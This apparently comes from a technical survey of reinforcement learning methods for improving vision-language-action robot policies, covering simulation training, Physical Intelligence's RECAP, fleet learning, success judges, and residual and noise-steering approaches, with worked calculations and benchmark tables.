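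On the Spatial suite, the full method reached 90.2%, compared with 85.8% without these extra rewards. Practical details had larger effects. The result was 80.0% without first training the value function for a few rounds, and 0.2% with a learning rate ten times higher.

The attempts also became shorter during training, which Lu and colleagues interpret as the model learning more efficient movements. Discounting favors faster successes. With $\gamma=0.99$ per decision, a success after 20 decisions is worth 0.82, compared with 0.67 after 40. But average length can fall without any successful attempt becoming faster, because failures usually run until the time limit. If successes take 100 steps and failures 300, raising the success rate from 60% to 90% cuts the average from 180 steps to 120. Measuring speed therefore requires looking at successful attempts separately.

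Chen and colleagues found a similar change in ManiSkill, where the demonstrations came from a motion-planning program. The cloned policy's attempts took much longer than the demonstrations. After reinforcement learning, the policy was about as fast as the program but did not surpass it. Chen and colleagues attribute the speedup to recovery from mistakes as well as to the incentive for speed.

### When the policy gives no probability

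The ratio $r$ in GRPO and PPO requires the probability of the action the robot took. A model with action tokens provides it directly, but models such as π0 and π0.5 generate continuous commands by flow matching. They start from random numbers $A^0$ and refine them in small steps into a chunk of commands $A^1$, based on the robot's observation $o$:

$$A^{\tau+\delta}=A^\tau+v_\theta(A^\tau,o)\,\delta.$$

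The network $v_\theta$ predicts which way to move the numbers at each step. To clone a demonstrated chunk $A$, training mixes it with noise $\varepsilon$ to get $A^\tau=\tau A+(1-\tau)\varepsilon$, and the network learns to point from the noise to the chunk:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,o)-(A-\varepsilon)\big\rVert^2.$$

Refining noise into a chunk of actions over several steps can produce smooth and dexterous movement, but it doesn't give the probability of the finished chunk. Chen and colleagues note that calculating that probability directly is inaccurate with only a few steps. Each step is also deterministic, so only the starting noise makes one attempt differ from another.

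Ren and colleagues (2024) found a solution for diffusion policies, which also turn noise into actions. Their method, DPPO (Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization), treats each refinement step as a separate decision. Each step includes Gaussian noise, so the probability density of its result is easy to calculate, and PPO can use these densities instead of the probability of the finished action. The reward comes only when the robot carries out the finished action, and PPO then makes the refinement steps that led to success more probable.

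Flow models lack that noise, so Chen and colleagues add some. Their Flow-SDE method draws the result of a refinement step from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_\tau^2\delta$ and mean

$$\mu_\tau=A^\tau+\left[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{2\tau}\big(A^\tau+(1-\tau)v_\theta\big)\right]\delta.$$

The second term in the brackets compensates for the noise. With small enough steps, the policy produces the same distribution of finished actions as before, but each noisy step now has a probability density that PPO can use.

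As a one-dimensional example, suppose the old mean is 0.50, the standard deviation is 0.10 and the sampled value is 0.60. If that attempt succeeds and the update moves the mean to 0.52, the density at 0.60 rises by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{0.10^2-0.08^2}{2\times0.10^2}\right)\approx1.20.$$

A shift of 0.02 therefore reaches the usual clipping limit. With a standard deviation of 0.20 and a sample again one standard deviation above the mean, the same shift would give a factor of only 1.10. This helps explain why Chen and colleagues found training unstable with very little noise.

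More noise also makes the robot less successful during practice. On LIBERO-Spatial, a π0 clone succeeded in 65.2% of attempts without added noise, 62.3% with a noise setting of 0.2 and 46.6% with a setting of 0.8. Yet the policy trained with more noise learned more from its practice. After 100 training steps, it succeeded in 98.1% of noise-free tests, compared with 73.1% for the policy trained with less noise.

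Flow-SDE adds noise to only one randomly chosen refinement step per chunk, which doubled training speed. A variant called Flow-Noise learns how much noise to add and performed about as well. Flow-Noise builds on a method from *ReinFlow* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

| Benchmark | π0 clone | π0 after Flow-SDE | π0.5 clone | π0.5 after Flow-SDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 57.6% | 96.1% | 77.1% | 97.9% |
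| ManiSkill | 38.4% | 78.8% | 40.1% | 90.9% |
| MetaWorld | 50.8% | 78.1% | 43.8% | 70.7% |
| CALVIN, five tasks in a row | 57.5% | 61.7% | 61.3% | 87.0% |

Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 to imitate just 40 LIBERO demonstrations, one per task. They then froze the vision-language part of the model and used reinforcement learning to train only the 300-million-parameter part that generates actions, so the gains came mostly from better control.

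On CALVIN, reinforcement learning in simulation raised π0.5's success rate by 7.0 points on the first task and by 25.7 points on the full sequence of five. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger gain on the sequence to less compounding error, but the same improvement on every task would also produce it. Raising the success rate on each task from 90.7% to 97.3% is enough to raise success on all five from 61.3% to 87.0%. The result shows that the policy became more reliable, but testing whether it recovers better from errors would require starting the robot in situations its own mistakes had led to.

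*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that cloning trains such a model at every stage of refinement, whereas reinforcement learning trains it only at the stages used in the rollouts. Changing the number of refinement steps afterward may therefore lose some of the gain. Success rates from tests with and without noise are also not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues turn the noise off for evaluation, whereas *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps it on because its policy is meant to continue learning.

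### From the simulator to a real robot

Li and colleagues trained SimpleVLA-RL entirely in simulation, then tested it on two real robot arms. Over four tasks with 50 attempts each, reinforcement learning raised average success from 17.5% to 38.5%. Stacking bowls improved from 38% to 70%. Picking up a bottle, which falls over if the gripper is slightly misaligned, improved only from 0% to 14%. Chen and colleagues report a similar result for one pick-and-place task, where the policy trained only by imitation always failed and the policy trained further in a realistic-looking simulation succeeded in 40% of attempts.

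Combining simulated practice with real demonstrations works better. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, first cloned a policy from 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task. They then ran reinforcement learning in simulation while continuing to imitate the real demonstrations:

$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\beta\,L_{\text{clone}}(D_{\text{real}}).$$

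$D_{\text{real}}$ is the set of real demonstrations, and $\beta$ sets how strongly they constrain the policy. The second term works much like a KL penalty, but it applies to real camera images, which the simulator cannot provide.

| Training | OpenVLA, real success | π0.5, real success |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
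| The same, then reinforcement learning with real demonstrations | 64.0% | 66.1% |

Most of OpenVLA's gain came from adding simulated demonstrations, but reinforcement learning added another 24 points. π0.5 improved most at opening a drawer, where its success rate rose from 10% to 65%. Each drawer figure comes from only 20 attempts, and the team tested one trained policy per condition, so the results for individual tasks are rough.

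Greater visual variety does not seem to explain the gain. On the pick-and-place task, Shi and colleagues used a video model to make 1,000 visually altered versions of the real demonstrations. A policy trained to imitate both these and the originals succeeded 67.2% of the time, compared with 81.3% for their full method.

### Learning the simulator

Simulated practice takes fewer resources than real practice, but simulation can still take most of the time. In *RL-VLA³*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that π0.5 took 9 seconds to produce a batch of 640 actions in ManiSkill, and the simulator took 22 seconds to compute the results. They had the simulator, the policy and the training program run without waiting for one another, which increased simulated steps per second by up to 85.2% without requiring more practice to reach the same success rate.

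Another option is to learn the simulator from recordings, as Dreamer 4 did for Minecraft. The learned simulator, called a world model, predicts what the robot's camera would show after each action, so nobody has to build a physical simulation of the task. *VLA-RFT* (2025) used reinforcement learning inside a world model to raise average success on the LIBERO benchmark from 86.6% to 91.1%.

The policy can learn to exploit the world model's errors. *ReCal-VLA* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how these errors affect GRPO. If the world model is equally optimistic about every attempt in a group, the error cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, but errors in how it ranks the attempts remain. For example, if all eight attempts would really fail but the world model shows one succeeding, that attempt gets an advantage of about $+2.6$, which trains the policy to repeat it.

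Their method mixes imagined attempts with attempts in the real target environment, which can be a physics simulator or a robot. It regularly replays recorded actions through the world model and compares the advantages $a$ that the model predicts with the true advantages $b$. The weight for imagined attempts is

$$\lambda=\frac{\sum ab}{\sum a^2}.$$

If $\lambda=0.4$, a predicted advantage of 1 corresponds on average to a true advantage of 0.4, so imagined attempts count 40% as much. When $\lambda$ is below 0.5, fully trusting the predictions would produce a larger error in the advantages than ignoring them. A related measure determines how many new attempts to collect in the target environment.

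The cloned policy succeeded in 40.5% of LIBERO attempts. Further training raised this to 61.2% when done only in the world model, and to 68.8% when done in a mixture of the world model and the simulator. The mixture achieved success comparable to training only in the simulator, with 43% fewer simulator attempts. On a real cloth-folding task, a policy trained on a mixture of world-model and robot attempts succeeded 84% of the time. This was within two percentage points of training entirely on the robot and required 72% fewer robot attempts. A flawed world model can therefore greatly reduce the real practice needed, provided the team keeps checking it against reality.

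### Will robotics settle on simulation?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder predicts that robot learning will follow the path of language models, starting with large-scale imitation, followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. Language models became more reliable when developers began training them on scores for their answers, not only on imitating text. Robot models have similar reliability problems, and Vedder considers it untenable for people to correct them by hand, as in DAgger, for every new task. Vedder is highly confident that the winning approach will be to recreate real situations in a traditional physics simulator, have the model practice there, and then return it to the real robot.

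The results so far support much of this prediction. Reinforcement learning in simulation improved every VLA model that Chen, Li and Shi and their colleagues tested, and the gains partly carried over to real robots. But the comparison with language models is imperfect, because a program can check a mathematical answer exactly, whereas a simulator only approximates what would happen to a real object.

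Simulated physics is least reliable for contact, liquids and soft materials. A small error in friction can determine whether a plug slides into a socket, and pouring water or folding a shirt requires simulating far more moving parts than pushing a can does. A policy might learn movements that work only because the simulated physics is wrong, and more training would reinforce them.

The experiments described here do not settle this objection. The drawer results show that simulated practice can help with tasks that involve contact, even when the simulation is imperfect. But the tasks in physics simulators involved solid objects such as bowls, cans and drawers. The one experiment with cloth used a learned world model instead, and still needed practice on the real robot. Physical Intelligence's RECAP method avoids inaccurate physics by learning from a robot's own attempts in the real world, where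 practice is slower and more expensive.

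## Retraining a robot policy on its own real-world attempts

An attempt on a real robot can take minutes, and afterward someone has to put the objects back. Physical Intelligence's RECAP method, published in November 2025, lets a robot learn a lot from a few hundred attempts per task. Robots collect a batch of attempts, the team retrains the policy on everything recorded so far, and the new policy collects the next batch. The company used RECAP to train π*0.6, a VLA model that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso.

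PPO and GRPO make the actions in good attempts more probable. RECAP instead marks every recorded action as better or worse than expected and trains the policy to imitate all of them, with the mark as an extra input. When the policy controls the robot, it always receives the "better" mark.

### The training loop

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, started from the company's π0.6, which combines a vision-language model of 4 billion parameters with a network of 860 million parameters that generates actions by flow matching. They pretrained it with the marks on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. For each task, they then followed these steps:

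1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on demonstrations of the task, with every action marked as better.
2. Run the policy on the robots. In some attempts, an expert watches and makes interventions, taking over the robot to correct a mistake.
3. Have people label each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Train a value function on all the data for the task.
5. Use it to mark each recorded action as better or worse than expected.
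6. Retrain the policy on all the data with these marks, then return to step 2.

Steps 4 and 6 start from the pretrained networks in every round, because continuing from the previous round's networks risked gradual drift. One round was often enough for a significant improvement.

### Predicting the steps to success

The reward is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the end of a success,}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failure,}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step,}\end{cases}$$

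where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. In a successful attempt, the total reward from any moment onward is therefore minus the number of steps left. People still supply only one label per attempt, but the reward also favors speed.

The value function predicts this total from the camera images and the instruction. Amin and colleagues scaled the total to between −1 and 0 for every task and divided that range into 201 bins. The network outputs a probability for each bin and trains with the cloning loss on the bin containing the attempt's total. The predicted value $V$ is the average of the bin values, weighted by their probabilities.

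The advantage compares two predictions 50 steps apart, which is one second at the robot's control rate:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=0}^{49} r_{t+k}+V(s_{t+50})-V(s_t).$$

Suppose the value function's output, converted back to steps, predicts 1,000 steps to success, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The advantage is $-50-900+1{,}000=+50$, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If a sleeve slips and the second prediction is 1,200 instead, the advantage is −250.

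A value function can identify a mistake made well before the visible failure. Physical Intelligence's announcement of π*0.6 (2025) describes a robot that struggles to insert an espresso machine's filter holder because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle. A good value function drops at the bad grasp, not at the failed insertion.

An action gets the positive mark if its advantage exceeds a threshold. The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the policy's own actions passed. For T-shirts and shorts, where the starting policy was reliable but slow, only about 10% passed.

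Amin and colleagues marked every human correction as positive, whatever the value function predicted, which they say is reasonable if experts always correct well. *BEE* (2026) reports that corrections are reliable along some dimensions of the movement and variable along others, so a single mark for the whole correction is crude.

### Why asking for better actions works

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy, the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. The value function is the average result of this policy, so the advantages of the policy's own actions average zero. For example, suppose the policy picks up a shirt with three different grasps, used 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, whose advantages are −20, +10 and +35 steps. The average advantage is $-10+3+7=0$.

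Keeping only the actions with an advantage above zero gives the second grasp a probability of 60% and the third 40%, with an average advantage of +20 steps. In general, removing the actions below a threshold $\epsilon$ cannot lower the average advantage, so it stays at or above zero.

The identity that compared a policy with its demonstrator also works with the reference policy in the demonstrator's place. If $\hat\pi$ chooses only among the remaining actions, then

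$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\hat\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[A(s_t,a)\mid A(s_t,a)>\epsilon\big]\Big]\ge 0.$$

Every term is at least zero, so the new policy does at least as well as the reference.

This proof assumes that the advantages are correct and that every situation has some action above the threshold. In practice, each mark depends on one second of one attempt, and a clumsy movement that happened to work can get a positive mark. The guarantee is also relative to the whole mixture, not the latest policy, so a round can produce a worse policy than the previous one. In box assembly, the number of boxes per hour fell after the first round and rose well above its starting level only after the second.

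Selecting among recorded actions also cannot produce a movement that no person or robot has tried. Amin and colleagues describe their method's exploration as largely greedy because new solutions come only from randomness in the policy and human interventions.

### Avoiding the probabilities of a flow model

PPO and GRPO need action probabilities, which flow models do not readily provide. RECAP does without them, because of Bayes' rule:

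$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{p(+\mid s,a)}{p(+\mid s)}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s,+).$$

The left side raises the probability of actions that are likely to be marked positive. The right side is the distribution of actions that were marked positive, which a network can learn by imitation. The team therefore kept the flow-matching loss used for cloning and added the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the input. This loss works for any recorded action, whoever took it, so demonstrations, corrections and old attempts all remain usable.

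During training, the team left the mark out 30% of the time, so the network also learned to act without it. The difference between its outputs with and without the mark shows which way "better" lies, and the robot can exaggerate that difference:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s,+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Setting $\beta=1$ gives the policy with the positive mark. Amin and colleagues sometimes used values from 1.5 to 2.5, but found that high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

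### Results for laundry, espresso and boxes

The main measure was throughput, the number of successes per hour, which depends on both speed and reliability. The table compares each final policy with the policy at the start of practice, which had already been trained on demonstrations of the task.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts collected | Throughput | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 without corrections, in each of two rounds | Up about 50% | Over 90% |
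| Diverse laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | 450 without corrections, 287 with | More than doubled | Below 90% |
| Double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 without corrections, 429 with | More than doubled | Over 90% |
| Box assembly | 600 seconds | 600 without corrections, 360 with, in each of two rounds | Doubled | About 90% each for folding and labeling |

Amin and colleagues report that failures on the button-up shirt and espresso tasks fell by about half, but the company announced that success at espresso more than doubled. These claims cannot both be right. If success more than doubled to over 90%, it started below 50%, and failures fell by a factor of more than five.

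When throughput doubles after practice, the success rates before and after show how much of the gain came from faster attempts. If success rose from 80% to 90%, attempts must also have become about 1.8 times as fast. If it rose from 45% to 90%, the higher success rate alone would account for the doubling.

The evidence that the robot got faster is clearer with T-shirts and shorts. The starting policy's success rate was already close to the maximum, so most of the 50% gain in throughput must have come from faster folding. The reward directly favored speed, and the strict threshold kept only the fastest tenth or so of the movements.

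The team also tested whether RECAP could remove a specific mistake. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position from which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time.

The company also ran the finished policies for long stretches without interruption. One folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home over more than two hours, and another assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. A third made espresso for 13 hours according to the paper, or for 18 hours (5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m.) according to the announcement. These runs show that the policies could keep working without getting stuck, which an imitation-trained policy that gets stuck once an hour could not do, but each is a single run and the company did not publish error counts.

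### Comparison with other ways of using the same data

On T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues trained two other policies on the data from RECAP's practice. One used a form of advantage-weighted cloning, which largely ignores poor actions, and reached a reasonable success rate but worked slowly. The other used a version of PPO with an approximate probability for the flow model and stayed stable only when each update was very small. Both had far lower throughput than RECAP and struggled to improve on the initial policy.

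PPO had to learn from a fixed set of recordings in this comparison, so the result does not show that it is a poor method for VLA models. It worked well for Chen and colleagues in simulation, where the policy could collect new attempts after every update. Both alternatives to RECAP also started from the ordinary π0.6, whereas RECAP's policy had already trained with advantage marks, so part of the gap may come from pretraining.

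### Separating practice from human corrections

The T-shirts and shorts task is the only one of the four main tasks in which the policy practiced entirely without corrections. Its results show that attempts and outcome labels alone can make a policy faster. For the other three tasks, the team collected both attempts and corrections and did not report a version trained without corrections, so the gains from each cannot be separated.

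The collar test does not answer the question either. The main text says the policy learned without any interventions, but the appendix lists 280 and 378 attempts with corrections, alongside about 1,000 without.

Amin and colleagues expect corrections and practice to help the policy in different ways. Corrections show the policy how to recover from large mistakes, as in DAgger, and lead it to solutions it would not find alone. But taking over a moving robot is disruptive, and people cannot do it consistently enough to refine details such as speed. As the shirt-folding policy approached the speed of the expert who collected its data, it became hard to correct at all.

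Two later projects changed how RECAP learns from failures and corrections. In *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), each intervention yields two versions of an attempt with the same beginning, one ending in the robot's failure and the other in the human's correction. The value function trains on both versions, which gives it a direct comparison between failure and success, while the policy trains only on the successful one.

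*SimPT* (2026) improves the marks themselves. A value function that scores the same attempts it was trained on may have partly memorized how they ended, as AlphaGo's first value network did with human games. *SimPT* therefore divides the attempts into five parts, scores each part with a value function trained on the other four, and smooths the predictions over time. A real robot plugging in a network cable succeeded in 18 of 25 scenes with standard RECAP and in 24 with *SimPT*, including the same 18. If the two methods were equally good, all six scenes where the results differed would favor the same method only about 3% of the time.

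### Physical Intelligence after RECAP

Ai, Amin and colleagues presented the company's next general model in *π0.7* (April 2026). The model is trained on both demonstrations and autonomous attempts, and its input includes the quality and length of each attempt. A user can then ask for a fast, high-quality attempt, much as a policy trained with RECAP is asked for actions with a positive advantage.

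Physical Intelligence's customers still improve their robots mainly through demonstrations. The company opened its latest models to other companies in October. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a process of collecting demonstrations, training the model, testing it on the robot and using the failures to decide what to demonstrate next. As in DAgger, the policy's failures determine the new data, but people supply all the new actions.

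### Sharing experience among 96 robots

A larger experiment separates corrections from practice more clearly. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes Collective Experience Learning, a method in which many robots practice the same task and share one policy. The experiment covered five tasks, including folding clothes, assembling a stool and packing a phone with its accessories. Training had three stages, and two robots that had contributed no data tested each policy in 120 attempts per task.

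| Policy | Average success over five tasks |
|---|---|
| π0 trained on demonstrations | 36.3% |
| The same, then trained on human corrections | 81.0% |
| The same, then practice without corrections | 97.3% |
| People controlling the robots remotely | 80.6% |

Corrections more than doubled the success rate without any reinforcement learning, so much of the first policy's weakness came from situations missing from its training data. They brought the policy about level with people controlling the same robots, and practice then took it well above that level. Imitation alone would not be expected to do this, although a clone can beat its demonstrators' average if it trains only on their successful runs.

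In the practice stage, people labeled each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. The policy trained only on successful attempts, as in REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0. Failures decided which parts of the successes to emphasize:

1. Take up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end of a failed attempt.
2. Search the successful attempts for the ten stretches that look most similar.
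3. Train more often on those stretches, and on the second before and after each.

If robots often fail while fitting the charger into the box, the policy trains more on successful attempts at that step. This method requires no value function.

With 16 robots, the selection raised success at packing a phone from 79.2% to 86.7%. Training equally on all parts of the successful attempts lowered it to 64.2%. Training a policy on its own successes can therefore make it worse, even when every label is correct.

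With 96 robots, success at the same task reached 98.3%. Each robot practiced for the same amount of time in both cases, so the larger fleet collected much more data. The experiment does not show whether 16 robots practicing six times as long would have done as well. With only eight robots, practice made the policy worse at this task and at assembling the stool.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* also compares the method with its own version of RECAP, which averaged 85.8% over the five tasks and 75.0% at packing a phone. But this version had only one round of practice, while the fleet's policy kept updating as the robots worked.

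Running so many robots creates problems that a simulator does not have. During the 96-robot run, which lasted most of a day, a fault occurred somewhere every 22 minutes on average. The system restarted the affected robots while the others continued, and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. Attempts and pauses also varied in length. In a replay of the day's records, making every robot wait for the slowest one before each update reduced the number of attempts to 33% of the actual 9,834.

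### Who decides whether an attempt succeeded?

Outside a simulator, someone or something has to judge each attempt by looking at it. Physical Intelligence's raters scored each attempt on several aspects of quality, and the team combined the scores into one label. People can apply subtle standards, such as whether a collar is centered, but at five seconds per label, they would need about 14 hours to judge the 9,834 attempts in the fleet's run, not counting the resets.

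A trained network can take over some of this work. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a system by Ghasemipour and colleagues (2025) that predicts how many steps remain and uses the predictions to reward the policy and to detect success. Judging each attempt this way takes little effort, but someone has to collect examples to train the network and check that it still works when the scene changes. The policy can also learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

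The judge must become more accurate as the policy improves. Suppose it mislabels 2% of successes and 2% of failures. If the policy succeeds in half its attempts, 2% of the recorded failures are really successes. If it succeeds in 98.3% of them, as the fleet's policy did at packing a phone, more than half of the recorded failures are really successes.

A general vision-language model can judge the outcome of an attempt without training for the task. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave such models the instruction and two photographs, taken before and after the attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra matched the human label on all 100 pairs and took 2.6 seconds on average. Four other models matched it on 95 to 98 pairs and took between 2.7 and 17 seconds.

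A perfect score on 100 pairs is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. Two photographs also cannot show what happened between them, such as a cup that fell over before the robot set it upright.

### Practicing without resetting the scene

Fang and colleagues used this judge in FIND, a system that also removes most of the resets. Its eight tasks form four pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. After each attempt, the vision-language model looks at the table and lists the tasks that are now possible. FIND then chooses among them at random, with weights of

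$$w_i=\max(\epsilon,\,1-\hat p_i),$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the success rate in the last 20 attempts at task $i$, and $\epsilon$ is a small minimum that keeps every task in practice. If the robot can currently do one task 90% of the time and another 40%, it practices the weaker one about 86% of the time.

Over five training runs, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people in separate tests. The final rate was 70.4% by the model's own labels, so there is little sign that the policy improved merely by exploiting errors in those labels.

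In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times, about once every 12 minutes. In 21 of these cases, the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position. So someone still had to stay nearby, even though nobody labeled attempts or routinely reset the scene.

The approach suits tasks that another task can undo, so it does not suit making espresso. It also needs a policy that already succeeds fairly often, because it is meant to refine existing skills. FIND left its large model, π0.5, unchanged and trained a small network to adjust the model's actions, whereas RECAP retrains its large model.

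## Adding a small learner to a frozen robot policy

Many groups that train robots through real-world practice freeze the clone (stop updating its weights) and train a much smaller network to adjust its actions. FIND, for example, trains a small network on top of π0.5. An hour or two of practice can turn a clone that usually fails at a task into a policy that usually succeeds, but the new behavior tends to stay close to the clone's.

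Freezing the clone saves computing power. Training OpenVLA-OFT can take about 62.5 GB of memory per GPU with a batch of only eight examples, according to Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*. Freezing also protects the clone's skills, because updating all the weights from a few dozen attempts can damage what it learned from thousands of demonstrations. If the small network performs badly, the team can switch it off and return to the original policy.

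The small network may also have fewer possible actions to search, which matters when every attempt takes time. In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a humanoid robot's cloned policy outputs 870 numbers at once, covering 30 steps of 29 joint positions. A network that corrects one step at a time has to choose only 29 numbers at each step.

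### Reusing every recorded step

The methods in this section all train a critic, a network that estimates the action value $Q(s,a)$. With a reward $r$ of 1 at the end of a success and 0 otherwise, training moves $Q(s_t,a_t)$ toward

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is the action the policy would take next and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The critic first learns the value of the last steps before a success. Those predictions then serve as targets for earlier steps, so the result gradually spreads back through the attempt.

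Each update needs only one recorded step, which can come from any source, as in RECAP, so the critic can reuse old data many times. This approach, called off-policy learning, needs far less practice than PPO, which requires new attempts after every few updates. On a simulated task of putting a lid on a box, Ankile and colleagues needed about 200,000 steps, while *From Imitation to Refinement* (2024), which used a PPO-based method, needed 40 million. At 20 steps per second, that is about 2.8 hours of movement instead of 23 days.

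### HIL-SERL: starting from scratch with human help

Off-policy learning can also work without a cloned policy. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presented HIL-SERL, which trains a small policy from scratch. Only its image-processing network is pretrained, on ordinary photographs.

Training starts with 20 to 30 recorded demonstrations. The robot then practices while a person watches and takes over when it needs help. A trained classifier detects whether the robot succeeded. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and half from practice.

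After 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, HIL-SERL's policies succeeded almost every time at tasks such as assembling a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Policies trained by imitation on the same amount of human data succeeded about half as often on average and took 1.8 times as long. These results showed that reinforcement learning on real robots could be practical, even with camera images as input.

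Later tests in *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) found that HIL-SERL performed poorly when objects could start in a much wider range of positions. It averaged 5.5 successes in 30 attempts across four tasks. With extra training it reached 27 of 30 at picking up a cube, but only 13 of 30 at a pool shot. A policy that starts from scratch has to learn to handle each new arrangement from its own few attempts, whereas a VLA model has already been trained on many arrangements.

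*ReF-HIL* (2026) keeps this design's demonstrations and live corrections but changes how the critic learns from the corrections. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several projects that use human interventions to fine-tune VLA models instead of small policies.

### Adding a correction to each action

In residual reinforcement learning, the small network receives the situation and the clone's action, and outputs a correction:

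$$a_t = a_t^{\text{clone}} + \pi_{\text{res}}(s_t, a_t^{\text{clone}}).$$

The critic scores the sum of the clone's action and the correction, and training adjusts the correction to raise that score. Ankile and colleagues' clone outputs a fixed chunk of actions, but the correction uses a new observation at every step, so it can respond when a hand starts to miss an object halfway through a chunk.

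They tested this on a humanoid with two five-fingered hands. A policy trained to imitate about 1,000 demonstrations with four objects succeeded in 14% of attempts with the hardest one, a small woolly ball. It failed because the hand hovered or missed. After 134 practice attempts with the ball, or about 15 minutes of robot movement, success rose to 64%. On a harder task, passing a package from one hand to the other, 76 minutes of practice raised success from 23% to 64%. The evaluators ran the old and new policies from matched starting positions without knowing which was which, so favorable scenes or biased judging are unlikely to explain the gains.

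Xiao and colleagues also train the VLA model on the improved behavior. They limit each correction to a range that they widen during training. Once the corrections work, they record attempts in which the frozen VLA model runs for a random number of steps before the corrected policy takes over. The successful recordings therefore show how to continue from awkward positions that the VLA model itself reached. Finally, they train the VLA model to imitate these recordings.

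A real cube-picking task gave unusually direct evidence that a model trained on Xiao and colleagues' recordings could recover from bad situations. Models trained on human demonstrations often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck, and succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts. A model trained on successes from a separate reinforcement learning policy, which had learned without the VLA model's help, succeeded in 16. Neither the demonstrations nor those successes included the corner. The model trained on Xiao and colleagues' recordings moved the cube away from the corner before grasping it, and succeeded all 30 times. The final training step was plain imitation, so the difference came from which situations the recordings covered, with reinforcement learning supplying the successful ways out of them.

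### Choosing the starting noise

When a flow or diffusion model adds no noise during refinement, its random starting numbers $w$ completely determine the chunk of actions:

$$a = \pi_{\text{clone}}(s,w).$$

Normally a random number generator supplies $w$, but in DSRL (diffusion steering via reinforcement learning) a small network chooses it. Suppose the demonstrators passed an obstacle on either side, and the clone goes left when $w$ is negative and right when it is positive. If the path on the right often ends in a collision, the small network can learn to choose negative values of $w$.

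Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, treat the clone as part of the environment, so almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can choose the clone's input noise. The method doesn't need the clone's weights, so it could improve a company's private model over the internet if the company let users set the noise. In the best real-world case, success rose from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 attempts.

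DSRL works only if some choice of noise produces a good action. In Dong and colleagues' tests, it averaged 19 successes in 30 attempts, hardly better than the 18.8 of the clone it started from. They attribute this to DSRL's being limited to actions the clone already covers.

### Scoring the clone's proposals

Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, leave both the clone and its noise alone. Their method, Q-Planning, samples up to 64 chunks of actions from the clone and has a critic score each one. The robot carries out a weighted average of the chunks, in which chunk $n$ has the weight

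$$w_n=\frac{e^{Q_n/\lambda}}{\sum_m e^{Q_m/\lambda}}.$$

After each round of practice, the team uses the successes and failures to update only the critic. The critic has about a billion parameters, which is small only compared with the clone.

| Real task | Clone alone | With a critic trained on demonstrations | After 100 practice attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 40% | 65% | 90% |
| Putting a card in a wallet | 25% | 40% | 80% |

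When the team instead trained the clone further on its successful attempts, the clone reached only 55% and 30%. Giridhar and colleagues attribute the difference to the failed attempts, which a critic can learn from but a clone should not imitate.

On LIBERO's long tasks, averaging chunks reached 99% after practice, while always choosing the highest-scoring chunk reached 95%. This is surprising, because the average of a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right goes straight into it. One possible reason averaging did better is that it depends less on any single score, which may be wrong.

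The published settings also limit how much the weights can differ. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ is 1, so the best chunk can count at most 2.7 times as much as the worst. Some of the improvement before practice may therefore come from the averaging itself, which a test with equal weights could check. Averaging cannot explain the improvement during practice, because only the scores changed then.

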